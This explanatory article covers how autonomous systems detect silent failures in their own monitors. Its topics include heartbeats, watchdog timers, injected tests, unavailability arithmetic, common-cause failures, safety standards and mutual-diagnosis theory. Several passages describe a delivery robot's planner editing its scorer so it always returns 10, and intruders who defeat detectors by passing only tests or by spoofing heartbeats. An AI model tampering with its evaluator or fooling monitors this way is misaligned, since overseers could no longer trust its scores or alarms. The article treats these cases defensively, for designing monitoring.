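# How autonomous systems check and protect their own anomaly detectors and quality evaluators

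## What it means for a system to monitor its own monitors

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include warehouse vehicles, industrial controllers and AI agents that operate a computer. Such systems usually also run software that monitors their work. An *anomaly detector* compares observations with a model of normal behaviour and reports departures from it. A *quality evaluator*, also called a grader or scorer in AI work, rates how well the system does its task. These programs, with the logs and alarms they use, make up the system's *monitoring layer*.

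The monitoring layer is also software, so it can crash, go out of date, or end up running code its designers didn't write. A fault there disables the part of the system that would have reported a fault. A system that monitors its own monitors can detect such faults and, ideally, repair them. *A self-help guide for autonomous systems* divides this ability into noticing a problem, assessing it and repairing it, and argues that artificial systems typically fail at noticing.

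### Levels, traces and trust

Researchers describe such designs as having an *object level*, which senses, reasons about and acts on the outside world, and a *meta-level*, which observes and can correct other parts of the same system, including other meta-levels. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, gives a toy example with building blocks. The object level predicts that moving a red block onto a blue one will cover the blue one's top. The meta-level predicts that the agent's knowledge of blocks is limited and that the agent may get confused. For this, it keeps a list of the object level's components, their current states, and a model of how they normally behave.

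One component can play both the meta-level and object-level roles. An anomaly detector that interrupts a route planner acts as a meta-level towards the planner, but it is also the object of whatever checks the detector. Most designers still keep the two roles in separate pieces of software. Yuan (2016), in *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems*, surveyed 107 papers on software that defends itself and found at least partial separation in 83% of them.

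To judge a program's inner workings, a meta-level needs a record of them, such as an *execution trace*, which shows which steps ran, in what order, and sometimes with what data. With traces, a detector can monitor the system's own processing as well as the outside world. It can then catch a problem Kennedy describes, in which reasoning dwells on irrelevant details although nothing unusual is happening outside the system. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a very simple detector of internal problems for AI agents. It reduces a run to a sequence of states and raises an alarm when, for instance, the agent stays in the same state for five or more consecutive steps. At a strict setting, the detector gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct.

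Inward and outward monitoring cannot replace each other. A detector that reads only the trace cannot determine whether the parcel went to the right person. A system that monitors only the outside world may be unable to tell whether an absence of alerts means that nothing is wrong or that its detector has failed. Hardware and sensor health checks can also miss task errors. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot may grasp the wrong cup without triggering a health alarm.

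A system needs quality evaluators as well as anomaly detectors because anomalies and failures are different. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI models write programs for five task domains, then changed the environment and recorded which failures were reported. In Seaquest, an arcade game about a submarine, a general monitor that had learned the usual ranges from 20 normal runs missed only 5% of the failures, but it also raised alarms in 69% of the cases where something had changed and the program still worked. A one-line rule that checked whether the program's successes had fallen below half their usual number missed 7% of the failures and raised alarms in 11% of those harmless cases. The general monitor is an anomaly detector, and the one-line rule is a simple quality evaluator. The rule did better overall here, but it needs an outcome that the program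 can read while it runs, and many tasks don't provide one.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as accepted dependence. The *trusted base* of a protection is the hardware and software that we must assume is sound for the protection to work. It is easy to define this base too narrowly. For example, if a detector learned its model of normal behaviour during a week of test runs, the protection also depends on nothing having been wrong that week.

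### A delivery robot and four ways to lose its monitoring

One example is a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its object level reads a laser range sensor, plans a route and drives. An obstacle-anomaly detector compares each sensor sweep with what its model of the building predicts for that spot. When the two differ by more than a set threshold, it raises an alarm, and the robot slows down and replans. After each trip, a scoring program rates the delivery from 0 to 10 using the arrival time, a tilt sensor under the parcel and the recipient's tap on a screen. The planner keeps whatever route settings raise the average score.

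According to Avižienis and colleagues, a detecting mechanism can fail by signaling a loss that has not occurred or by missing one that has. On the robot, these two failures have quite different causes.

Suppose the detector's process crashes. The robot receives no alarms, but it also received none yesterday, when the detector was working and the corridors were clear, so the alarm log looks the same for both days. This is a *silent failure*, in which a component stops doing its job and gives no sign of it. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a service that delivers nothing at all.) If the detector also sends a "still running" signal every second, the crash shows at once because the signal stops. If the robot keeps a trace, the comparisons are missing from it. A crashed scorer is easier to catch because there are fewer scores than deliveries, such as thirty-one scores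 for forty deliveries, unless other code fills the gaps with the last known value. A detector can also fail partially, when one part of its code keeps sending the signal but the part that does the comparing never runs.

Drift out of calibration is slower. The range sensor begins to read long, and after some months a chair one metre away registers at 1.3 metres. Every process is still running, and the trace looks much as it did before the drift. The robot has only small signs to go on, such as late alarms, harder braking and an occasional touch against a chair leg. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, lists similar signs, including repeated replanning and longer task times, which can indicate shrinking safety margins even when no single event counts as a failure. A drifting tilt sensor instead lowers the scores week by week, although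 the parcels arrive as upright as ever, and the planner changes its routes to fix a problem that does not exist.

The robot can catch drift only by comparing its readings with a value it knows by other means, such as the distance to a wall behind its charging dock. A second range sensor also helps, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. The same survey warns that redundant components may share software, communication, power or calibration. If a technician calibrated both sensors against the same misplaced target, their readings will agree but both will be wrong.

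An outdated model of normal does harm even when nothing in the monitoring layer is broken. If the building's owner replaces a plaster wall with glass, the robot's laser passes through it and the detector raises an alarm on every trip. Somebody will complain about those alarms, but a failure that raises no alarm is worse. Cao and colleagues recorded one in a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. The program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the experimenters made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check was never triggered, no alarm went off, and rescues fell to zero. The robot could fail the same way if it checked that the parcel tray empties when a recipient taps the screen, but a new reception desk kept it from ever reaching a recipient.

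This was not an isolated case. The checks in programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of the five domains, though they caught all eight in the remaining one. It is also hard for a detector to question an outdated model when it has only that model to judge by. In Kennedy's view, this requires a further meta-level, whose own model is then open to doubt, and so on without end. She proposes to avoid this regress by letting meta-levels check one another, an idea that Kennedy and Sloman (2003) had tried in a simple virtual world in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*.

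Last, suppose someone or something alters the monitoring layer. The detector's threshold might change from half a metre to fifty metres, or the scoring program might return 10 whatever happened. The robot still receives its "still running" signal every second, with no alarms and its highest scores yet. An inward-looking detector may register a difference if the new code runs different steps. If only a stored number changed, the trace can look the same, and the robot would have to compare the file with a known good copy stored out of reach of whoever or whatever made the change.

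An empty alarm log could therefore mean that the corridor is clear or that any of the four troubles has occurred. The robot needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, and even then it can rarely determine the cause from the symptom, because a bug or a thief could cause the same crash.

### Accident, intruder, and the system itself

Accidental faults are the oldest concern. Hardware wears out, radiation flips a bit in memory, a developer makes a mistake, or a technician loads the map of the wrong building. These faults are unintended, and they do not adapt to the system's defences.

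Intruders do adapt. Avižienis and colleagues define them as malicious entities, human or not, that try to exceed any authority they have to alter or halt a service, change the system, or access confidential information. Their examples include hackers, malicious software and corrupt insiders. A thief who wants parcels to disappear unnoticed has a good reason to make the robot's scorer count every trip as a delivery.

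The remaining source is the system itself, and no attacker is needed. The robot's planner keeps changes that raise the score. If it can change the file that contains the scoring rule, an edit that makes the rule return 10 raises the score more than any improvement in driving could, so the planner keeps that edit. The planner need not represent the edit as cheating, because it only has to try changes and keep those that raise the score. This is called *evaluator tampering*, a change to the code, data or records that produce a score, after which the score no longer measures the task.

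Cao and colleagues did not test for tampering, and an independent evaluator scored their programs in deployment. Their setup still shows the milder half of the mechanism. The improvement loop kept a new version only if it did the task better, so nothing in it rewarded reliable checks, and the checks it produced were mostly unreliable. The 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues has no obvious place for a system that corrupts its own evaluator. In their scheme, malicious faults require someone whose objective is to do harm, and accidental faults come from mistakes or physical causes. The nearest entry is probably the developer's bad decision to leave the scoring file open to the planner, which explains how the tampering became possible but not what led the system to tamper.

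The source of a fault matters because each defence is designed for a particular source. Running three copies of the scorer and taking a majority vote works well against random memory errors, which are unlikely to affect two copies in the same way at once. But if the copies run the same code, an intruder who finds a flaw in one has found it in all three, and a planner with write access to all three only has to make its edit more than once. A checksum, a short number computed from the scoring program's file and stored beside it, reveals a flipped bit, but an intruder can compute a new one to match the altered file. A digital signature whose key never enters the robot stops that intruder, but it does little about the planner if the planner can submit new versions of the scorer and an automatic process signs whatever it receives.

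Yuan makes the related point that most existing security measures protect a system at its boundary and are therefore ineffective against insiders. A planner that edits its own scorer is an insider from the start, with credentials its designers gave it. Removing its write permission closes that route, but it doesn't correct a tilt sensor that has drifted, and it protects the scorer from changes even if the scorer is wrong.

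Each of these defences shifts trust to something else, whether the program that counts the votes, the holder of the key, or the operating system that enforces permissions. Some systems have no good place to put that trust. Yuan notes that in networks without a central controller, each node is as open to subversion as any other. The papers in the survey left largely unanswered how to protect the meta-level in these networks.

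### What theory, experiment and the field record can show

Some claims about monitoring layers are supported by proofs, which can cover every case at once, and others by tests on selected cases. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a detector for systems of several AI agents that decides whether a recorded run violates a formally stated property, along with a machine-checked proof that the detector meets its specification. The paper notes that most deployed tools of this type have no such proof. Even with a proof, the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that, in simulated driving scenes chosen to be difficult, an added monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the vehicle's own software did not signal. The article attributes a miss to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor,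 but the danger to people on the road is the same in either case.

Experiments let researchers plant faults and count how many go unreported, which is nearly impossible in normal operation because nobody knows the true number. But experiments cover only a limited range of conditions. In Seaquest, the domain that Cao and colleagues studied most heavily, five kinds of change account for 187 of the 295 failures. In Kangaroo, another of their arcade games, the programs' own checks missed 55% of the failures, but when the researchers pool all the standard programs and allow for the small number of programs and changes, the interval for the share missed extends as low as 8%. Figures like these show that the problem exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a given robot will have it.

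Field records reflect real wear and real attackers, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, conservative use or chance. Monitoring failures are especially hard to count because a record contains only the failures that somebody noticed. A dead detector is recorded only when something else, often an accident, reveals the fault. If a robot's detector is down all day but the robot meets no obstacles, the log looks normal. Field counts of monitoring failures are therefore best read as lower bounds.

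## Theory: detectors that fail without giving a sign

### How much an empty alarm log is worth

In a quiet corridor, a dead detector looks the same as a working one because neither raises alarms, so silence is weaker evidence that readings are normal when the detector might be dead. Suppose that 1% of readings from the delivery robot's range sensor are anomalies, and that a working detector catches 95% of them and never raises a false alarm. Among 10,000 readings, 100 are anomalies. The detector flags 95 of these and stays silent on the other 5 and on the 9,900 normal readings. If the detector is certain to be working, the chance that an unflagged reading is an anomaly is therefore 5 in 9,905, or about 0.05%.

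Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the detector is dead. A dead detector misses all 100 anomalies, so the expected number of misses rises from 5 to 14.5, and the chance of an anomaly behind a silent reading rises to about 0.15%. That is still small because anomalies are rare, but it is three times what the robot would calculate if it assumed the detector was working. If the detector is certainly dead, silence carries no information, so the chance goes back to 1%.

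Waiting for an alarm is a slow way to find out whether a detector is dead. A dead detector is silent on every reading and a working one on 99.05% of them, so one silent reading raises the probability that the detector is dead from 10% to just under 10.1%. It takes about 230 silent readings in a row to reach 50%, and that assumes the readings are independent, which successive views of the same corridor are not. If anomalies are ten times rarer, it takes about 2,300, so a dead detector goes unnoticed for longer in safer surroundings.

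A planted anomaly is much more informative, because whoever plants it knows what the detector should do. A working detector misses 5% of these tests, and a dead one misses all of them. One missed test raises the probability that the detector is dead from 10% to 69%, a second to 98%, and a third to about 99.9%. A single flagged test shows that the detector was working at that moment, given that it never raises false alarms. The 99.9% figure depends on a working detector's misses being independent. If the three tests are copies of one anomaly that falls in the detector's blind spot, a working detector misses all three, and the probability stays at 69%.

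Part of the difficulty comes from reducing a detector's output to "alarm" or "no alarm". Many detectors compute a deviation score for every reading. NASA's Meta Monitoring System (Tech Briefs, 2022) learns how such scores are distributed in normal and in anomalous operation, then computes how probable each new score would be in either case. NASA built it to reduce false alarms and misses, but scores can also help reveal a failed detector, because they continue and vary even when nothing is wrong. A crash would stop the scores, but a detector stuck at a typical normal score would still look healthy unless something also checked that the scores vary.

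### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and injected tests

The robot's detector sends a "still running" signal, called a *heartbeat*, every second. While heartbeats keep arriving, the receiver can rule out a crashed process, a halted computer and a broken connection, but not drift, a wrong threshold or a stalled comparison.

A *watchdog timer* adds a deadline and an automatic reaction. It is a countdown, usually in a separate circuit with its own clock, that the detector's program must reset before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the countdown runs out and the circuit restarts the processor or stops the robot. Which failures the timer catches depends on where the programmer puts the reset. A reset in a general housekeeping routine shows only that the routine is still running. If the program resets the timer only after comparing a complete sensor sweep with the map, the timer also catches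 a stalled comparison, but not one that runs on time and gives the wrong answer.

Both devices are weaker against an intruder. Stolfo, Greenbaum and Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Self-monitoring Monitors*, note that an attacker who gets between a monitor and its audience can keep the heartbeat going while the monitor's core functions are disabled. An attacker might also kill the monitor and start a substitute before the next signal is due, so the interval has to be shorter than the time this swap takes. But very short intervals cause false alarms on a busy network, because a late reply looks like a missing one.

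Injecting a test anomaly checks whether the detector actually detects. For example, the test might add a phantom obstacle to the range data and check that an alarm follows. If it does, everything between the point of injection and the alarm worked at that moment for that kind of obstacle. The test can't reveal faults upstream of that point, such as a broken laser. To test the laser too, a technician can place a real box in the corridor.

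Test results also go out of date. In *Towards Effective Anomaly Detection in Complex Dynamic Systems*, Zoppi (2017) took a detection method that had worked well on an air-traffic management system, whose functions rarely change, and applied it to a crisis-management system whose services change often. The detection scores were comparable to the earlier ones only after he widened the monitoring, gave the detector information about which services were running, and retuned it. He then confirmed the improvement by injecting specific types of anomaly into the crisis-management system and a second system. He concluded that such detectors need frequent reconfiguration. A test passed before a reconfiguration is evidence only about the earlier version of the detector.

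All of this assumes that the detector responds to a test as it would to a real anomaly. That assumption can fail without anyone intending it. If the phantom obstacle always has the same shape and always appears at three in the morning, a detector that learns from its own logs can learn to detect the phantom and little else. An intruder can cause the same failure deliberately by disabling the detector for everything except the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the detector flags nothing and a further 1% chance that it flags every test but misses every real anomaly. Three flagged tests eliminate the first possibility but raise the probability of the second from 1% to about 1.3%, partly because a working detector misses 5% of tests and this one misses none. Each further flagged test of the same sort raises that probability again.

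The remedy is to make tests hard to tell from real anomalies by varying them, drawing them from recorded incidents, and injecting them at random times, as close to the sensor as possible. The robot will then brake for a simulated anomaly unless something cancels the alarm. The component that holds the test schedule and cancels these alarms must be kept where the detector cannot read it. It also becomes part of the trusted base, because a fault in it could cancel a real alarm.

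### How long a fault stays hidden

The 10% chance of a dead detector was an assumption. Reliability engineers derive such a number, called the *mean unavailability* or average probability of failure on demand, from how often a component fails and how long the failure stays hidden. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines it as the average probability that a component cannot perform as required during an interval, usually the time between two tests.

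*Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the average probability that a component has an undetected failure, assuming the component fails at a constant rate λ and is fully tested every τ hours. At time t after a test, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average of λt over the interval is λτ/2. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half an interval.

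A detector that fails silently 0.00001 times an hour, or once in about eleven years, and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has a mean unavailability of 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4%. The exact formula gives 4.25%; NTNU recommends the approximation only where λτ is below 0.01, and here it is 0.088. Unavailability rises steadily from zero just after a test to 8.4% just before the next. Without testing, it would reach the 10% of the earlier example after about fourteen months.

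An hourly self-test that finds 90% of the faults cuts the share of time the detector is dead from 4.4% to about 0.44%. Those faults stay hidden for half an hour on average, which adds almost nothing to the total. The other 10% remain hidden until the yearly test and contribute a tenth of 4.4%. In the calculation about silence, the chance that a silent detector is missing an anomaly falls from 0.09% to 0.055%, which is close to the 0.05% for a detector that is certain to work.

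Running the self-test every minute would add almost no benefit, because nearly all of the remaining 0.44% comes from faults the test cannot detect, however often it runs. Increasing the share of faults it can detect from 90% to 99% would cut the 0.44% tenfold.

The yearly test may also miss some faults. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, adds a term for these faults, which stay hidden for the system's whole life. If the example detector has no hourly self-test and its yearly test finds only 90% of faults, its mean unavailability over a ten-year life is about 8.3%, and more than half of that comes from the 10% of faults the test misses.

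The formulas suit parts that wear out or break at random. A programming error that makes the detector miss glass walls is present from installation, and neither a failure rate nor a test interval describes it if the routine tests never include glass. The PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a separate term for such "test independent failures" (*PDS Method Handbook*, 2010). According to NTNU's notes, the term covers systematic failures, which the international standard IEC 61508 does not quantify. More frequent testing does not reduce it. For a software detector, this term may well be the largest part of the total, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

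### A second detector and the causes it shares with the first

A second detector is the obvious safeguard against a dead one. If either can raise the alarm alone and they fail independently, the probability that both are dead at time t is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. For two of the detectors above, each tested yearly and without a self-test, the average is 0.26%, compared with 4.4% for one.

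Redundant components often fail together from a shared cause, such as a bad calibration target, a faulty update or damp in the same corridor. This is called a *common-cause failure*. In the usual model, a fraction β of each component's failures have common causes, and each of these disables every copy. The pair's mean unavailability is then βλτ/2 from common causes plus an independent part, given by the earlier formula with λ replaced by (1 − β)λ. With β at 10%, the total is about 0.65%, and common causes account for two-thirds of it.

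The table extends the same arithmetic to other arrangements, all with a yearly test.

| Arrangement | No common cause | β = 10% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Two, either suffices | 0.26% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Three, any one suffices | 0.02% | 0.45% | 0.67% |
| Three, two must agree | 0.77% | 1.06% | 1.21% |

If failures were independent, a third detector would cut unavailability about fifteenfold. With β at 10%, it cuts unavailability by less than a third, because the shared part stays at 0.44% however many copies there are. The model probably overstates the shared part, since a shared cause does not always disable every copy. The PDS method halves it for three detectors when any one suffices. Requiring a majority vote raises unavailability, as the last row shows, but designers choose it because one faulty copy cannot then raise a false alarm by itself.

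Designers have usually had to guess β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among 2,239 gas detectors they found 74 dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught, 20 of which involved a common-cause event. For fire detectors, the count was 19 of 65 such failures. They suggest a general β of 15% for both groups, up from 7% in the industry's data handbook. For the pair of detectors above, using 15% instead of 7% raises the mean unavailability from 0.53% to 0.84%. The counts are small and differed widely between installations, some of which recorded no common-cause events for certain equipment, so 15% is a rough guide even for gas detectors. These data don't give a β for software, where identical copies share every bug and separately written checkers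 can share errors too.

Staggering the tests improves reliability without extra equipment. If a technician tests both detectors on the same day, both are least reliable just before that day. NTNU calculates that testing one detector halfway between the other's tests cuts the independent part by 38%. It also halves the longest time that a shared failure can stay hidden, since a test of either detector exposes it. With β at 10% and prompt repair, the total falls from 0.65% to about 0.35%.

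### How safety standards count latent faults

A *latent fault* is a fault in a protective component that stays unnoticed until the component is needed. Engineering standards give designers credit for finding such faults but differ in how they count them.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect from those they miss. *Diagnostic coverage* is the detected share of the total dangerous failure rate, so the hourly self-test above has 90% coverage. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for a single channel, which multiplies the total dangerous failure rate by the channel's mean downtime. The example detector is down for an average of about 438 hours per failure, which again gives 0.44%. The formulas also include repair time, and for redundant channels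 they use separate common-cause fractions for detected and undetected failures.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, classifies faults by how many it takes to cause harm. A single-point fault can cause harm alone. As *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* explains, the standard's single-point fault metric counts faults that are dangerous only in combination as safe. A car whose backup sensors could all fail unnoticed might therefore score well on it. The *latent-fault metric* covers such unnoticed faults. Texas Instruments, a chipmaker, describes it as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing latent faults. The targets rise with the seriousness of the hazard, which the standard grades from A to D. Systems Synapse, an engineering blog, lists at least 60% for level B and at least 80% for level C. This percentage does not show how long the remaining faults stay hidden, so it cannot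 replace an estimate of the failure rate. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance, notes that a correct estimate under ISO 26262 has to include pairs of faults in which one is latent.

Machinery safety standards also account for failures in the diagnostics themselves. According to an engineer's blog at the chipmaker Analog Devices, ISO 13849 assumes that diagnostics fail dangerously at no more than half the rate of the safety function they check. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 treats diagnostics as functions in their own right. They must either meet the same reliability requirements as the safety function or be tested every two years, assuming the whole system has a full test every ten.

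The current hardware part of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor. The current Part 2 of IEC 61508, which covers the design of safety systems, dates from 2010. IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The new edition introduces requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Outside the hazard and risk analysis, it sets no requirements of its own for malicious action and refers readers to separate security standards. A high diagnostic coverage therefore accounts only for accidental failures, not for an intruder who disables a detector and its self-test together.

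### When good outcome measures are enough

A practical reader may object that all this is unnecessary, because the monitoring is good enough if the parcels arrive upright and on time, and someone will find out why if they stop arriving. Some evidence supports this objection. In the Seaquest tests of Cao and colleagues, a one-line success check did better overall than a general anomaly monitor. Looking inside a system is also sometimes impossible. Zoppi monitored the operating system and the network because the services running on them were often proprietary or too numerous to instrument.

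The strength of the objection depends largely on how often real hazards test the detector. Suppose nobody tests the example detector, so its owner learns that it has failed only when a hazard arrives and no alarm sounds. If hazards come once a week on average, the chance that the detector has already failed when one arrives is about 0.17%, far lower than with a yearly test. If they come once in ten years, the chance is about 47%.

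Outcomes can replace internal monitoring of a detector when four conditions hold: the detector's job comes up often, a miss shows in the outcome, the result arrives soon, and a miss does little harm. A detector that warns a robot of chairs comes close to meeting all four, because the robot encounters chairs daily and a bump at walking pace usually does no lasting damage. A gas detector meets at most one of them, that a miss shows in the outcome. Hauge and colleagues define the failures they counted as those that a functional test or an actual demand typically reveals, and for a gas detector an actual demand is a leak. Some recorded accidents have revealed in this way that an alarm had stopped working.

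Outcome measures also cannot reveal that a backup sensor has failed while the primary sensor still works, however quickly the outcomes arrive. Deliveries continue as before, and the failure shows only when the primary sensor is lost too and there is no backup to replace it. A backup therefore needs its own tests, even when the outcome measures are good.

The objection also depends on the outcome measure being reliable. The robot's outcome measure is its scoring program, which can fail as silently as the obstacle detector. Complaints from recipients arrive more slowly, but the robot's own faults are less likely to corrupt them because they do not pass through that program.

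## Theory: components that test one another

A second detector also needs testing, as does whatever tests it, so the chain of checks seems endless. Kennedy calls this the homunculus problem, after the idea that a little person inside the head does our thinking, which doesn't explain who does the little person's thinking.

### Where the chain of monitors can end

Designers can stop the chain at a top level that they trust without checking. On the delivery robot, this might be a supervisor program that checks the obstacle detector and the scorer while nothing checks the supervisor. Kennedy objects that such a top level cannot independently monitor itself, so no further check would catch an attacker who alters its failure-detection code. The risk depends on what the top level contains. Fifty lines of code in read-only memory leave far fewer opportunities for bugs and attacks than a program that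 learns a model of the whole robot. But fifty lines can check only simple things, such as whether a process has stopped or a file has changed.

Kennedy's alternative is to have the meta-levels monitor one another, in a ring instead of a chain. In the version with two meta-levels, both also monitor the object level, so every component has at least one monitor. All three have to run at the same time. If they ran in turn, starting with the object level, a failure that stopped it could keep both meta-levels from ever running. Repairs also have to be coordinated so that the meta-levels don't interfere with each other. Kennedy and Sloman built prototypes with two or three meta-levels. Kennedy accepts that some gaps in coverage will remain in practice.

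In a ring, every component is monitored, but the arrangement doesn't show which reports are correct. When one meta-level reports that another has failed, the one making the report may be the one at fault.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a monitor that works by inference uses the same capacity it is evaluating, so a compromised system cannot reliably diagnose itself. Checking that monitor takes a second monitor, which needs a third to check it, and so on. Sarma concludes that only a direct interrupt ends this regress, meaning a mechanism outside the reasoning process that halts it without making any inferences. The paper's examples are a hand that jerks back from a hot stove and the hardware watchdog timer. The paper is mainly about whether AI systems trained to maximise a reward can follow norms, but its argument about monitors applies to any machine.

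A watchdog timer keeps working when the main program hangs, but its own circuit can also fail silently. Like a trusted top level, the timer therefore ends the chain of checks with a part that has to be trusted, in this case a clock and a counter.

The simplicity that makes a timer trustworthy also limits what can trigger it. Sarma wants the interrupt to respond when the system is about to cross a boundary, such as asserting something without enough evidence. A timer cannot detect this, so something else has to compare the behaviour with the boundary, and that comparison can be wrong. It is also unclear which comparisons count as inference. Sarma's example is an autopilot that cannot detect that contradictory instrument readings have compromised it, yet a few lines of code would detect the contradiction by comparing the readings.

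Research from the 1960s on fault diagnosis in computers showed that a group of fallible units can identify its own faulty members, even if none of them has been verified, as long as not too many are faulty at once. This contradicts another assumption of the regress argument, that a checker is useful only if something else has verified it.

### Units that test each other

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), the report that preceded their 1967 journal article, Preparata, Metze and Chien describe a system whose units test one another. Each test gives one of two verdicts, sound or faulty. A sound tester is always correct, but a faulty one may give either verdict, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. The complete set of verdicts is the *syndrome*, and the problem is to identify the faulty units from it.

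With two units, it can be impossible to tell which is faulty. Suppose two detectors on the robot each report the other as faulty. The first, the second or both could be faulty, and repeating the tests doesn't help because a faulty unit can give the same verdict again. Kennedy's two meta-levels would be in this position if they disagreed and had no evidence except each other's reports.

A third unit solves the problem if at most one of the three is faulty. Let A test B, B test C, and C test A. Suppose A reports that B is faulty and C reports that A is sound. If A were faulty, C's report would be false, so C would be faulty too, but at most one unit is. So A is sound, and its report about B is correct.

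Preparata and colleagues proved that when up to t units may be faulty, a system can identify all the faulty ones only if it has at least 2t + 1 units and each unit has at least t testers.

If up to t units can be faulty, 2t units are too few to identify the faulty ones. The units in each half could report their own half as sound and the other half as faulty, and the verdicts would be the same whichever half was faulty. Each unit also needs at least t testers. If it has only t − 1 and all of them are faulty, no reliable verdict shows whether the unit is sound or is the last of the t faults.

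Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two requirements are sufficient if no two units test each other. When units do test each other, a system can meet both requirements and still fail. For example, suppose a system has five units, up to two of which may be faulty. A, B and C all test one another, D and E test each other, and C also tests D and E. Every unit then has at least two testers. But if C is faulty and D and E each report the other as faulty, the results don't show which of the two is faulty, because C's verdicts are unreliable and A and B test neither D nor E.

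Hakimi and Amin also found the conditions for the general case. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) states them for n units as the two requirements above plus a third. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units must test more than p units outside the group. In the example, n = 5 and t = 2, so when p = 1, any two units must test at least two others between them. The example fails this requirement because A and B test only C.

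### Decoding a table of verdicts

Preparata and colleagues give a design for five units that avoids this problem. The units form a circle and each tests the next two, so A tests B and C, B tests C and D, and so on to E, which tests A and B. Each unit has two testers and no two units test each other, so the design can identify any two faults.

Suppose one round of tests gives these ten verdicts.

| Tester | on A | on B | on C | on D | on E |
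|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | faulty | faulty | – | – |
| B | – | – | sound | faulty | – |
| C | – | – | – | faulty | faulty |
| D | sound | – | – | – | sound |
| E | sound | faulty | – | – | – |

Counting votes doesn't work here. B's two testers both report B as faulty, but D's two testers also both report D as faulty, and C and E each have one faulty verdict and one healthy verdict.

Because at most two units can be faulty, the table shows which ones are. D and E both report that A is sound. If A were faulty, both reports would be false, so D and E would also be faulty, making three faults. A is therefore sound, and its verdicts are correct, so B and C are faulty. Since there can be no more faults, D and E are sound. The two verdicts against D came from B and C.

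The same holds for every other case within the limit of two faults. There are 16 cases in all: no fault, five single faults and ten pairs. Because faulty units can give any verdicts, these cases can produce 181 different tables, but each of those tables fits only one case. Ten verdicts can form 1,024 tables. If one of the other 843 appears, more than two units must be faulty, provided that sound units always give correct verdicts.

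The system needs fewer tests if it can make repairs in stages. If each of the five units tests only the next one, a single round cannot always identify two faults. Suppose E reports A as faulty and every other verdict is "sound". A might be the only faulty unit, or B might be faulty too, with A wrongly reporting it as sound. A is faulty in either case, so the system can replace it, and the new A then gives a reliable verdict on B. Preparata and colleagues call this *sequential diagnosis*, in contrast to *one-step diagnosis*, which finds all the faults from one round.

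Sequential diagnosis saves more tests as the number of faults grows. One-step diagnosis of six faults takes at least 13 units and 78 tests. A sequential design with 13 units needs 23 tests, and a simple ring needs 17 units and 17 tests. However, sequential diagnosis may take several rounds of repair, and some faulty units stay in service until the last round.

### Agreement without a trusted reader

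In the model, as Antonante and colleagues describe it, an external entity collects the table of verdicts and decides which units are faulty. Fast algorithms exist for this, so it can be done while a system is running. But the chain of monitors still ends at a component that has to be trusted, because a fault in this entity could lead it to judge a sound unit faulty. Its job is easier than that of most monitors, since it needs no model of normal behaviour and only has to reason about the table.

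Each unit could collect the verdicts and decode them itself, which would remove the need for a trusted reader. This works only if all the sound units have the same table of verdicts. A faulty unit might send "B is sound" to one unit and "B is faulty" to another, and the sound units could then reach different conclusions.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, study this difficulty through a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. When one participant sends a value to the others, a solution must ensure that all the sound receivers settle on the same value and that, if the sender is sound, they settle on the value it sent.

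Three units cannot meet both conditions if one of them may be faulty and messages are unsigned. Suppose A sends a verdict to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. In the first case, A is sound and sends "faulty" to both, but C is faulty and tells B that A sent "sound". B must settle on "faulty", because A is sound and sent that verdict.

Now suppose A is the faulty unit. It sends "faulty" to B and "sound" to C, and C correctly passes "sound" on to B. B receives the same messages as before, so it must again settle on "faulty". By the same reasoning, C must settle on "sound", the value A sent it. B and C therefore have different tables, even though both are sound.

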